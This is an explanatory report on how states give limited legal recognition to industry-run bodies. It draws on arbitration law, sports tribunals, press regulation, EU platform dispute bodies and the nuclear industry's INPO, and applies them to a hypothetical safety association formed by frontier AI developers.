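# How states grant limited recognition to industry-run safety bodies, and what such recognition requires

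## What it means for a state to recognise an industry body

Recognition is a legal act by which a state gives some effect to what a private body decides, certifies or prescribes. Governments often do this. For example, courts enforce debts set by private arbitrators, safety regulators accept products that meet standards written by manufacturers' own engineers, and an organisation funded by stockbrokers can take away another stockbroker's right to trade. Recognition is limited when the state restricts its subject, reach, legal effect or duration, and keeps the power to review or withdraw it. The recognising authority is the court, agency or minister that grants recognition and can withdraw it.

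States have long recognised industry bodies in commerce, medicine and finance, but they are only beginning to do so in artificial intelligence. California passed a law in September 2026 on designating independent verifiers, while the leading US laboratories reportedly plan a standards body that no government would oversee.

### Five companies and a contract

A case without state recognition makes it easiest to see what recognition adds. Suppose that five frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) sign a contract. Each developer promises to put every new model through a common safety test before release, and to pay $20 million into a shared fund if it breaks the rules. They set up a small association to run the test, and no government takes part in the arrangement.

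A year later one of the five releases a model without testing it. The other four can sue for the $20 million, and they can expel the offender, which then loses the use of the association's mark. Both remedies are weaker than they look. American courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum that works as a punishment rather than as a reasonable estimate of loss, and English courts refuse when the sum is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. If the clause fails, the four must prove what the breach cost them. That may be very little, because an untested model mainly endangers the public, who are not party to the contract. Expulsion is a penalty only if membership was valuable. A company that expects trouble can also resign, after whatever notice the contract requires, and owe nothing for what it does afterwards.

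A contract among the five also cannot bind anyone outside it. A sixth developer that never signed owes the association nothing, and may well profit by releasing sooner. A consumer protection agency can still sue a member that passed the test. Nor can the parties exempt themselves from competition law. Competition authorities watch closely when rivals agree on the conditions for releasing their products. If the agreement breached the EU or British prohibition on anticompetitive agreements, it would be void, and the association could not enforce its rules or its fine.

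Debra Valentine, a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a century of American enforcement against industry self-regulation as moving from "instinctive aggression to watchful encouragement". That is some comfort to the five, but it describes policy, which can change. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) expects industry-run organisations to become a primary means of governing AI in the United States soon, but still treats antitrust as the central legal limit on them.

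### The legal effects, from weakest to strongest

Recognition can supply some of what the contract lacks. How much it supplies depends on what effect the state gives the body's work, and the possible effects vary widely.

- Toleration: officials know about the body and leave it alone, as American officials do with the film industry's own age ratings.
- Enforcement of decisions: a court lends its power to a ruling between parties who agreed to accept one, so that a merchant who wins an arbitration can collect through the courts from a loser who will not pay.
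- Weight as evidence: a judge or agency takes the body's rules or findings into account and stays free to depart from them, as when a court in a negligence case looks to an industry code for what a careful firm would have done.
- Presumption of conformity: whoever meets a named standard counts as meeting the legal requirement it covers until someone shows the contrary, which is how a toy maker in the EU can rely on a harmonised European safety standard.
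- Deemed compliance: the body's approval replaces a government inspection, so that an American hospital with accreditation from the Joint Commission, a private accreditor, can qualify for Medicare without a routine state survey.
- Binding power over a whole industry: firms must obey the body in order to do business at all, as US brokers who deal with the public must obey FINRA, the securities industry's regulator.

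Toleration is at the bottom of the scale and barely counts as recognition, because it involves no legal act. The forms above it are ranked more by whom they affect than by how severe they are. A presumption of conformity ranks above court enforcement of an arbitral award because it affects people who never agreed to it, such as a child who plays with a toy presumed to conform. Enforcement can be harsher than any effect of a presumption, since a court may seize a company's assets, but the company agreed beforehand to arbitrate.

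In *Self-Regulation*, Ogus (1997) distinguishes two scales. One measures how free a body's rules are from government control, from rules private to a firm to rules approved by a minister. The other measures legal force, from voluntary standards to rules that carry public penalties. The two can vary independently, so an industry code approved by a minister may still carry no sanction.

None of the six effects by itself shields a body from competition law. A legislature has to grant that protection separately. *Decentring regulation* (Julia Black, 2001) describes how British bodies that regulated professions could, at the time, ask the Secretary of State to designate their rules. Designation exempted those rules from the ban on anti-competitive agreements.

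### Forsyth's typology and how far it carries over

The most careful account of the options between suppression and absorption comes from the study of village courts. In *A Typology of Relationships between State and Non-State Justice Systems*, Miranda Forsyth (2007) surveyed writing on more than 20 countries and sorted how states treat customary and religious justice into seven models. Her later book, *A Bird that Flies with Two Wings* (2009), describes them at length. The last column below is this report's extension of her scheme to industry.

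| Forsyth's model | An example she gives | Nearest industry counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | Botswana makes it an offence to sit in an unauthorised customary court | A competition authority dissolves the body as a cartel |
| Tacit acceptance | Police in Timor-Leste leave many village disputes to the chief and council | Regulators leave a voluntary code alone |
| Active encouragement, no formal recognition | South Africa's police and justice ministry backed peace committees in a poor township | A ministry praises a code that has no legal force |
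| Limited formal recognition | Samoa's Village Fono Act confirms the powers of village councils | Courts or agencies give the body's findings some weight and keep the last word |
| Exclusive jurisdiction in a defined area | Nigeria's sharia courts hear cases on Islamic personal law | The body alone decides one class of question |
| State coercive power | A South African bill of 2008 had magistrates enforce traditional courts' orders | Courts or agencies enforce the body's penalties |
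| Complete incorporation | Botswana's authorised customary courts apply the state's penal code | A public agency absorbs the body |

The models differ by degree, but Forsyth finds two points where the relationship changes in kind. The first is formal recognition. Once a state declares a body's decisions legitimate, it has to settle who supervises the body and who hears appeals. The second is when the state backs the body with its coercive power. Regulation then becomes heavier, and the source of the body's authority changes. A chief who can call on the police, for example, depends less on the village's goodwill and may take less trouble to keep it.

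Samoa, for example, gives limited recognition to its village councils. A 1990 statute confirms that a council, or *fono*, may exercise authority according to its village's custom, and lets it impose fines and work orders. The state does not enforce these penalties. The council's jurisdiction is not exclusive, so a court can try the same person for the same act, though it must take the council's punishment into account in sentencing. A villager can appeal to the Land and Titles Court, a state court, which may allow the appeal, dismiss it or send the matter back. The Supreme Court later held that a council cannot banish anyone and may only petition the Land and Titles Court to do so.

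Some critics of this arrangement say that the Act entrenched the power of title-holders over everyone else, and councils have ordered banishments and, in the worst cases, violence. Others complain that state judges have taken away a traditional sanction without understanding it. Victims can appeal, but Forsyth observes that they have often lost a home or been injured by the time the appeal ends. A developer whose product an industry body wrongly blocked for nine months would be in a milder version of that position, as would members of the public harmed by a wrongly cleared product before a review could correct the mistake.

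Several of her findings apply well to industry bodies. Botswana's police tolerate, and sometimes support, chiefs' courts that the statute forbids, so the written law is a poor guide to how the state actually treats them. In Nigeria, people often prefer unofficial traditional courts to the customary courts that the state set up, which suggests that a state can burden a recognised body until its users go elsewhere. Kötter (2012), in *Non-State Justice Institutions*, notes that Ethiopian law requires the federal sharia courts to follow the Civil Procedure Code, but those courts answer to no other level of the state judiciary, and nobody can hold them to it. Kötter also found that strong states, including Germany and the United States, recognise such institutions too, so recognition does not in itself show that a government is weak.

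The analogy has some serious limits. Forsyth's scheme concerns adjudication, whereas an AI safety body would mostly write standards and inspect. She also places private arbitration with state enforcement near the top of her spectrum, beside chiefs' courts backed by magistrates. For industry, such arbitration belongs near the bottom, because companies choose their arbitrator, unlike villagers, who mostly do not choose their chief. Most importantly, the worry in a village is that powerful insiders will mistreat weak ones, whereas the members of an industry body can usually look after themselves. The people at risk from it are customers, would-be competitors and bystanders. An appeal route for members, the safeguard Forsyth's sources rely on most, does not protect these outsiders.

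Forsyth calls the scheme a beginning, based on data that are often incomplete. Her survey found few relationships in which state and non-state systems supported each other. She doubts that fully exclusive jurisdiction exists anywhere, since most states keep at least some control.

### Black's four kinds of self-regulation

Forsyth asks what the state accepts, while Black asks how government came to be involved and distinguishes four relationships between government and an industry that regulates itself collectively.

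In mandated self-regulation, the government requires or designates a group to write and enforce rules within a framework that the government sets. In sanctioned self-regulation, the group writes the rules and the government then approves them. In coerced self-regulation, the industry regulates itself in response to a threat of legislation, and the government may already hold a reserve power to impose its own rules. In voluntary self-regulation, the government has no direct or indirect role.

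These labels do not indicate a scheme's legal effect. *Self-Regulation*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours markets over regulation, lists film ratings among the schemes that arose under some degree of government pressure. That puts them closer to the coerced kind than to the voluntary kind, yet they are at the very bottom of the scale of legal effects. The five AI companies' contract would be voluntary if they signed it unprompted and coerced if they signed it to head off a bill, even though the text would be identical.

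Ogus reports that self-regulators in advertising and on commodity exchanges began to enforce their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat of public intervention. A credible threat may therefore improve enforcement more than weak recognition does. But Ogus also warns that the threat often isn't credible, because the industry knows that intervention is expensive.

Official vocabulary is little help here. Black notes that the Canadian government wrote in one guide that "there is nothing voluntary about self regulation", because it used the term only for powers delegated to the professions, while other governments used it for codes with no official involvement. She also notes that Australian and British guides from around 2000 described self-regulation as unsuitable for activities that pose particularly high risks. For frontier AI, this advice counts most against purely voluntary self-regulation,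 because the Australian guide treated industry codes backed by legislation as a separate category, co-regulation.

### Why states grant recognition and why bodies want it

For a legislature, recognition is a form of delegation, and the case for it is mostly about cost. Ogus sets out the reasoning. People in the trade know its techniques better than officials do, so they can write and interpret rules with less research and monitor compliance more cheaply. Firms may deal more openly with a regulator they trust. Less formal procedures make the rules quicker to amend, which matters a lot where the technology changes every few months. The industry also pays for the regulation, whereas a public agency would normally draw on taxes.

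The last of these advantages is also a reason for suspicion. A government can take credit for consumer protection while the costs, in higher prices or fewer competitors, do not appear in any public account. Ogus cites one economist's remark that under self-regulation "regulatory capture is there from the outset". For licensed occupations, he collects fairly strong evidence that lawyers, dentists, dry cleaners and sellers of eyeglasses earned more than the competitive level, and less conclusive evidence for architects and several medical professions. All of it predates 1997 and much of it concerns individual practitioners, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect among a handful of very large companies. The mechanism, however, still applies. Ogus attributes the harm to the monopoly that state delegation usually confers. A body that only tests products for willing members has no such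 monopoly, but the danger grows as recognition gets closer to giving it binding power.

One reason industry bodies want recognition is that people may ignore their decisions without it. In Forsyth's survey, chiefs in Malawi complained that this happened to them because they worked outside the constitutional framework, and they asked for their old powers back. The five companies suing over a doubtful penalty clause have much the same complaint.

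Free-riding is the other reason. Where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves, all sellers gain from a shared reputation for quality, but each can save money by letting its own quality slip while the others maintain that reputation. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for its members, exists partly to stop this. Ogus reports a prediction that such bodies will be viable where monitoring costs little, there are few local markets and customers can easily change supplier. Five AI companies selling worldwide plausibly meet the conditions about markets and customers. Low-cost monitoring is more doubtful, since the association would need access to its members' unreleased work. The association also cannot monitor a sixth company that has not joined. Only a state can bring that company in, either by making membership compulsory or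 by making it noticeably less convenient to stay out, for instance by requiring an inspection from which members are exempt.

### Four questions to ask of any grant

"Recognised", "approved" and "accredited" can each describe anything from a minister's praise to deemed compliance. The useful test of the effect of recognition is what a court or an agency must do differently because of it.

Recognition can bind different people to different extents. Under a proposal by Western Australia's law reform commission, which Forsyth describes, Aboriginal communities would have set rules for everyone within a physical boundary, but nobody would have had to submit to the community's sanctions, and the police would have kept full discretion to charge. For an industry body, the equivalent is to ask separately how far recognition binds members, non-members, regulators and the injured public.

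Nearly all the same proposal's conditions for recognition concerned who sat in the group: a representative of each family or social group, equal numbers of men and women, and proof of majority support in the community. The proposal largely did not regulate the group's procedure or penalties. A state could instead regulate a body's rules, decisions or money, and each choice requires an official with the time and knowledge to check.

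Forsyth lists more than thirty questions for states considering recognition, some as detailed as fees and note-taking, but none is about how a state would withdraw recognition. That omission may be reasonable for a customary court, since the village will be there whatever the statute says. It matters more for an industry body, because firms will have built their compliance around it and the agency that relied on it may no longer employ anyone who can do the inspections.

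## Getting courts to enforce a private body's decisions on disputes

The five developers with the $20 million clause could strengthen it without any government's permission by adding a sentence to their contract that sends disputes to arbitrators. If one member broke the rules and refused to pay, the other four would get a decision from the arbitrators, called an award, and take it to a court. Courts in most countries will enforce an award without reviewing whether the arbitrators were right.

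The state sets its conditions for enforcing arbitration awards in general law and checks them only when somebody brings an award to court. No minister has to approve the arbitrators beforehand, so this is the easiest kind of recognition to obtain. An award binds only the people who agreed to arbitration.

### From a signature to a court order

The process starts with the parties' written consent to arbitrate. The main treaty is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), known as the New York Convention. More than 170 states have joined it, and each must respect written agreements to arbitrate and must enforce awards made abroad. The treaty covers permanent arbitral bodies as well as arbitrators whom the parties appoint for a single case, so a standing industry panel qualifies.

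The law must allow private parties to arbitrate the dispute. Debts and breaches of contract nearly always qualify, while criminal guilt and the grant of a divorce do not. American and European courts let arbitrators decide competition claims but keep some control over the result.

The tribunal must then notify both sides and give each a fair chance to present its case. If a company has received proper notice but stays away, the tribunal can decide without it.

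The arbitrators must also be impartial. Since August 2025, English law has given them a continuing duty to disclose anything that "might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts" about their impartiality (Global Arbitration News, *The Arbitration Act 2025 enters into force in the UK*, 2025). The law firm WFW advises parties to avoid appointing the same arbitrator repeatedly. That will be hard in frontier AI testing, a small field where most qualified people have worked for one of the developers or hope to.

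Finally, the winner takes the award to a court. An English judge can give permission to enforce it like a judgment. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, the winner has a year to ask a court to confirm the award, and the contract should state that a court may enter judgment on it. The court can then seize the loser's assets.

### What the loser can argue

Article V of the New York Convention gives the losing party five grounds, and it must prove the one it relies on:

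- the agreement was invalid, or a party lacked the legal capacity to make it;
- the loser had no proper notice or could not present its case;
- the award deals with matters that the parties never submitted;
- the tribunal's membership or procedure departed from what the parties had agreed;
- the award is not yet binding, or a court in its home country has suspended it or set it aside.

A court can also refuse enforcement on its own initiative if its country's law does not allow arbitration of the subject or if enforcement would conflict with that country's public policy. The court may still enforce the decision even when the losing party proves a ground for refusal.

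The Convention applies mainly to awards made in one country and enforced in another. National law governs how a losing party can challenge an award in the country where it was made, and England allows somewhat more court review than the United States.

| The loser's argument | New York Convention, Article V | English Arbitration Act 1996 | US Federal Arbitration Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tribunal had no authority over the dispute | Ground for refusal | Challenge under section 67 | Court can annul if arbitrators exceeded their powers |
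| The loser had no fair hearing | Ground for refusal | Challenge under section 68, if the irregularity caused substantial injustice | Court can annul, for example if arbitrators refused to hear material evidence |
| An arbitrator was biased | No separate ground; courts consider it under procedure or public policy | Section 68, or removal of the arbitrator during the case | Court can annul for "evident partiality" or corruption |
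| The award offends public policy | Ground for refusal | Section 68, or refusal of permission to enforce | Narrow ground that judges developed |
| The arbitrators got the law wrong | No ground | Appeal under section 69 on English law, usually only with the court's permission, unless the parties excluded it | No statutory ground; some courts still annul for "manifest disregard" of the law |
| The arbitrators got the facts wrong | No ground | No ground | No ground |

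The last row matters most for a safety panel, since the disputes it decides would often depend on a technical fact, such as whether a model had passed a test. Parties who want fuller review cannot easily get it, because the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that a contract cannot add to the federal statute's grounds for review.

English courts also now recheck less when a losing party disputes the tribunal's authority. *The Arbitration Act 2025*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the court will not rehear evidence. Nor will it accept a new objection that the party could with reasonable diligence have put to the tribunal. The court can depart from either rule if the interests of justice require it. According to Hunton's *Arbitration Act 2025*, the new Act also lets a court that upholds the challenge send the award back to the tribunal.

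These rules were designed for disputes between two businesses that both freely chose to arbitrate. Courts and legislatures have had to decide what happens when that is only partly true.

### Religious tribunals

The London Beth Din, a rabbinical court, decides commercial disputes between people who sign an agreement to accept its ruling. Its awards have the same standing as any other arbitrator's. The Arbitration Act 1996 lets parties choose rules that are not the law of any country, so the Beth Din can apply Jewish law. An AI panel could use the same provision to apply a safety code that no legislature has enacted.

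English courts can refuse to enforce an award because of what it would require them to do. In *Soleimany v Soleimany* (1998), a father and son disputed the profits from smuggling carpets out of Iran. The Beth Din awarded the son a share because the smuggling made no difference to his claim under Jewish law. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award. The illegality was plain from the award's text, and the two men's agreement to arbitrate could not oblige an English court to help them share the proceeds.

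Ontario withdrew recognition from family arbitration decisions made under religious law. In 2003 a Muslim organisation announced that it would offer family arbitration under Islamic law, as some Jewish and Christian bodies already did under theirs. Marion Boyd, a former attorney general, reviewed the question for the province and in 2004 recommended keeping religious arbitration with added safeguards. She had found no evidence that arbitration systematically disadvantaged women. Opponents replied that the women most at risk were the least likely to come forward, a fair objection to any private process that doesn't publish its decisions.

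The government sided with the opponents. Under a 2006 statute, a decision in a family dispute has no legal effect unless the decision-maker applied only the law of Ontario or another Canadian jurisdiction. Couples can still ask a rabbi or an imam for advice and follow it, and the statute did not change commercial arbitration under religious rules. In family arbitration under Canadian law, each spouse must get independent legal advice, and the couple can agree to arbitrate only after the dispute has arisen. The timing rule keeps people from signing away their rights before they know what the dispute is about.

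### Sport and forced consent

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne hears appeals against penalties that sports federations impose. Athletes agree to its arbitration long before any dispute, and they have little choice. The International Olympic Committee founded the CAS in 1984, and at first paid for it and chose many of its members. Swiss judges nonetheless accepted it in stages. In 1993 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court treated the CAS as a genuine arbitral tribunal, but warned that its ties to the Committee could disqualify it in a case to which the Committee was a party. The CAS moved under a separate foundation the next year. In 2003 the Federal Supreme Court held that the CAS was independent enough to decide even cases to which the Committee was a party.

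Swiss judges rarely overturn CAS decisions, but in 2012 they annulled an award that allowed FIFA, football's world federation, to ban the Brazilian player Matuzalem indefinitely unless he paid a former club more than €11 million. They held that threatening to exclude him from his profession indefinitely went too far as a way to collect a debt. In 2007 they had refused to enforce the tennis player Guillermo Cañas's waiver of his right to appeal, because he had to sign it to compete. He had signed the arbitration clause under the same pressure, but they upheld it, partly because he could still appeal to the Swiss courts.

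Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, tested this reasoning. The International Skating Union banned her for two years in 2009 over abnormal blood values, and the CAS upheld the ban. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that she had not freely accepted arbitration, since her only alternative was to give up earning a living from her sport. Her arbitration was therefore compulsory and had to offer the guarantees of a court. A majority thought the CAS independent enough, but the court held that the CAS's refusal to give her the public hearing she asked for breached her right to a fair trial.

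After the Strasbourg court considered whether the CAS was a fair tribunal, the EU's Court of Justice considered who should review the CAS's rulings on law. Royal Football Club Seraing, a Belgian club, had sold an investment company a share in the economic rights to several of its players. FIFA's rules prohibit such sales, so FIFA fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering players for four registration periods. The club lost at the CAS and then in the Swiss courts. It also argued in Belgium that FIFA's rules broke EU law, but a Belgian rule treated the CAS award as already final.

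The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association* (2025), held that Belgium could not apply that rule. A CAS award about sport as an economic activity in the EU cannot be final between the parties, or count as evidence for or against third parties, until a court in a member state has been able to check it against EU public policy, which includes competition law and free movement. The reviewing judge must be able to examine how the arbitrators interpreted those rules and applied them to the facts, and to grant interim relief. The judge does not re-examine the arbitrators' findings of fact.

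*Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, objects that the ruling invites courts to intervene outside the two established occasions, annulment and enforcement. That could make awards less final. The risk seems small for ordinary commercial arbitration, because the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that review may be limited where people arbitrate by choice. The court based its stricter approach on a federation's power to regulate and punish everyone in a trade, whatever they sign. The ruling covers only sport, but this reasoning would fit an industry body with similar power over AI companies fairly well.

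### The British press

In Britain, politicians tried to give publishers an incentive to use arbitration. After an inquiry into phone hacking by newspapers, a Royal Charter of 2013 set criteria that a press regulator could choose to meet. Most of the regulator's board must be independent of the press, and none may be serving editors. The regulator must be able to order corrections and fine a publisher up to 1% of turnover, capped at £1 million, but it may not prevent publication. It must also offer arbitration at little or no cost to people with legal claims against its members.

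A separate body, the Press Recognition Panel, decides whether a regulator meets the criteria. In October 2016 it recognised Impress, whose members are mostly small and independent publishers. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which covers most national newspapers, has never applied. Its members regard the Charter as a way for politicians to interfere with the press.

Parliament expected a rule on legal costs to overcome publishers' reluctance to join a recognised regulator. Under section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a publisher outside a recognised regulator would normally have paid the claimant's costs even when it won in court. A member would have been protected from costs if the claimant could have used arbitration instead. But section 40 needed a minister's order to take effect, and no minister made one in the eleven years before Parliament repealed it in the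 Media Act 2024. Members of a recognised regulator still have some protection from exemplary damages (damages meant to punish), but courts rarely award these, so large publishers have not considered the protection a good enough reason to join.

IPSO also runs an arbitration scheme, and courts can enforce its awards under the same Arbitration Act as Impress's. Official recognition therefore added nothing to the legal force of an award. The value of recognition depended almost wholly on section 40, so when ministers left that section unused, the big publishers lost very little by staying out. A similar incentive for AI companies should take effect automatically on a fixed date.

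### Online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, platforms must engage with outside dispute bodies but need not follow their decisions. If a platform removes a post, leaves one up or suspends an account, Article 21 lets a user who disagrees take the dispute to a certified body of the user's choice. The national regulator certifies the body for up to five years and can revoke the certificate. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the conditions for certification. A body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, have relevant expertise, follow fair and public rules, and pay its members in a way that does not depend on who wins. A certificate from one member state is valid in all 27.

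A dispute settlement body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform bears the cost. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the outcome is not binding on either, and the user can go to court at any stage.

*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) recounts that EU lawmakers made the dispute bodies' decisions non-binding because they feared that binding ones would privatise the courts. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had tested a different design in an experiment that influenced the law. In their laboratory game, which imitated content moderation, outside review made providers' decisions more accurate, but the ruling was binding on the provider, and users paid a real fee that they recovered only if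 they won. The EU dropped the binding effect and made the fee optional. Competition for users then drove the fee to zero at all eleven certified bodies. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They run a working group for platforms, which pay for every case, but their account of how the fee disappeared is convincing.

The caseload is growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and it made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. In 72% of those decisions, the user won by default because the platform never supplied the disputed content. When staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. This rate cannot be generalized to all platform decisions,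 because users choose which cases to bring and platforms choose which content to send. Account suspensions had the lowest review rate, with staff able to review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

Winning a dispute often doesn't change what the platform does. User Rights, a German body, received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected about half as inadmissible. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in concluded cases, the content ended up as User Rights recommended 64.9% of the time. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% on Meta's platforms. Two of the authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in stronger duties on platforms, but that interest doesn't easily explain such a wide gap between two companies under the same law. The gap suggests that compliance with a non-binding ruling depends mostly on the company.

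*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, found that the mechanism is operational but depends on clearer law and better cooperation from platforms. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission is now taking evidence for a wider evaluation of the Digital Services Act, due by November 2027.

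Default decisions show what binding effect would add. An arbitrator can also decide against a party that stays away, and a court will then collect the money. A platform that ignores Appeals Centre Europe loses on paper and may keep the account suspended. (Chinese law closes a similar gap in mediation by letting the parties ask a court to confirm their settlement.)

### A dispute panel for AI developers

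Suppose the five developers set up a standing panel in London, with three arbitrators per case, and give it the power to decide every dispute about their common safety test.

An order to pay money is the easiest to enforce, and it also avoids much of the developers' problem with the penalty clause. In *Pencil Hill v US Città di Palermo* (2016), an English judge enforced a CAS award that included a contractual penalty, even while assuming that English law would have struck down the clause. The policy of honouring foreign awards outweighed that objection. American courts would probably reach a similar result, since a mistake about penalties is an error of law and the federal statute does not let courts review awards for such errors. The arbitrators must still accept the clause before there is an award to enforce. Swiss law would help with this, because it requires judges to reduce an excessive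 penalty instead of cancelling it.

The panel could also order a member to test a model, or to delay its release until the tests are done. English law gives arbitrators much the same power as a judge to order a party to act or refrain from acting, and American courts confirm such awards too. Time is a bigger difficulty, because a company can release a model overnight. The *Arbitration Act 2025* helps by providing for emergency arbitrators, who can act before the full panel exists and whose orders an English court can enforce. It also confirms that courts can make supporting orders against third parties, which might include requiring a cloud provider to preserve the records of a training run. Emergency orders are less certain to be enforced abroad, because countries disagree on whether they count as awards.

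Courts are less likely to enforce a prohibition the longer and vaguer it is. They would probably enforce a three-month delay for a specified test. An order to release nothing until the panel is satisfied looks more like the ban on Matuzalem. If four companies ask arbitrators to keep a fifth company's product off the market, a European court will check the award against competition law, however carefully the panel worked.

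A court would almost certainly refuse to enforce an order forbidding a member to report a dangerous incident to the authorities. The association would not need a court to carry out the panel's decision to expel a member or withdraw the association's mark, although the member could sue to reverse either action.

The five founders are large companies with good lawyers, so nobody would doubt their consent. But if insurers or cloud providers dealt only with members, a start-up that came along later would have to accept the panel or leave the business, much as Pechstein had to accept the CAS or stop skating. The panel should therefore offer from the beginning what judges have demanded of compulsory arbitration: a public hearing on request, arbitrators whom the founders do not control, and access to a court on questions of public policy.

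None of this binds an injured outsider. Suppose the panel clears a model and criminals then use it to wipe a hospital's records. The hospital never agreed to arbitrate, so it can sue the developer in an ordinary court and dispute any of the panel's findings. The developer may offer the panel's decision as evidence of reasonable care, but the judge can give it little or no weight. The decision doesn't bind regulators or prosecutors either. The developer's customers are a partial exception, because many accept an arbitration clause in the terms of use. American courts generally enforce such clauses, while European and British consumer law restricts them.

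The hospital also gains nothing from the panel, because it cannot bring a complaint there and the $20 million goes to the shared fund. The developers could change that with a standing offer to arbitrate, at their own expense, with anyone who claims that their models caused harm. The offer would bind the developers from the start, but a victim would be bound only by choosing to accept it after the dispute had arisen, as Ontario requires in family arbitration. The British press criteria include a similar arrangement for people wronged by newspapers. Arbitration would suit a hospital with a provable loss better than thousands of people who each lost a little, or who never learned that an AI model was involved.

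## Making an industry body's standards or inspections count in law

If the hospital with the wiped records sues, the developer will probably reply that it tested its model the way the rest of the industry does. How much that reply helps depends on whether the law treats those tests as evidence, as deemed compliance or as grounds for a presumption of conformity.

### Industry custom as evidence

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. Radio bulletins had forecast the wind, and four other tows had already taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. The crews of the two tugs missed the forecast because their own radio sets, the only ones aboard, did not work. The tugs' owner could fairly say that not supplying radios was normal, since only one company on the coast did.

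In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable for lacking a suitable radio, which was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent practice, but wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The courts therefore have the last word on what care requires.

That passage is broader than the case needed. Hand found that the towing trade had no general custom about radios, because some tugs carried them and others did not. He wrote that a court can then at least say that the careful firms were right and the others too slack. This narrower point may matter more to frontier developers. If one of the five delays a release to run an extra test and the other four do not, a victim can use the careful company's practice as evidence against the others. An association that publishes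 its members' safeguards would give future plaintiffs more of this evidence.

Industry custom can be evidence for or against a company. A company that ignored its industry's code will have to explain why, and one that followed the code can cite that as evidence of care. The victim still has to prove carelessness. Courts may also discount a code that the defendants wrote themselves, especially if it requires little more than they were already doing.

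Medicine is the main exception. American courts traditionally let the profession's customs define what a careful doctor would do. English courts long did much the same, but in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords allowed judges to reject a body of medical opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. Courts defer to doctors because they doubt their own ability to judge treatment. AI developers could similarly argue that their work is too technical for courts to judge, but they don't belong to a long-established profession with duties to the people their work may harm.

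### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear power has a cautious version of deemed compliance, in which private inspections replace some of the government's. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that they acted without federal direction, although the presidential commission on the accident endorsed the idea. The utilities feared that an accident at one company's plant could ruin all of them, which gave Rees's standard history its title, *Hostages of Each Other*.

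*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked at the time. A team of about 20 people evaluated each plant site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were engineers and managers from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two more on site, and took another week or two to write and review its findings. It watched operators in simulator exercises and examined maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO avoided checklists so that plants would not aim only to tick boxes.

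Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it immediately. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites earned a 1, and INPO congratulated only those sites at the conference dinner.

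Grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to their plants and charges utilities with good grades less. Its representatives may read the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies. A utility that leaves INPO must show NEIL that it has arranged equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 none had tried. Insurance alone was evidently not enough, since utilities already had liability cover from a different insurer, owned by outside shareholders, before Three Mile Island, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He suggests that mutual insurers are better at making competitors police one another.

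The industry's favourite example of INPO's power also shows how much INPO needed the government. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but they had too little effect. Its concerns then prompted the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to order the plant to shut. When the company proposed a recovery plan, a panel INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Trout, drawing on Rees, describes INPO bringing down two executives, apparently in the same affair, by passing damaging information to the NRC. By the time the executives left, the company had been under peer pressure for more than three years, and that pressure succeeded only after the NRC had closed the plant.

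### What the nuclear regulator accepts and what it keeps

The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO set out how much the government would rely on the industry's inspectors. It was not legally binding, and the NRC could depart from it whenever its duties required. The NRC intended to "recognize INPO evaluations" and to cut back its own inspections where they duplicated INPO's, provided that INPO's programme kept working and the NRC could review it effectively. A newer memorandum took effect in September 2013.

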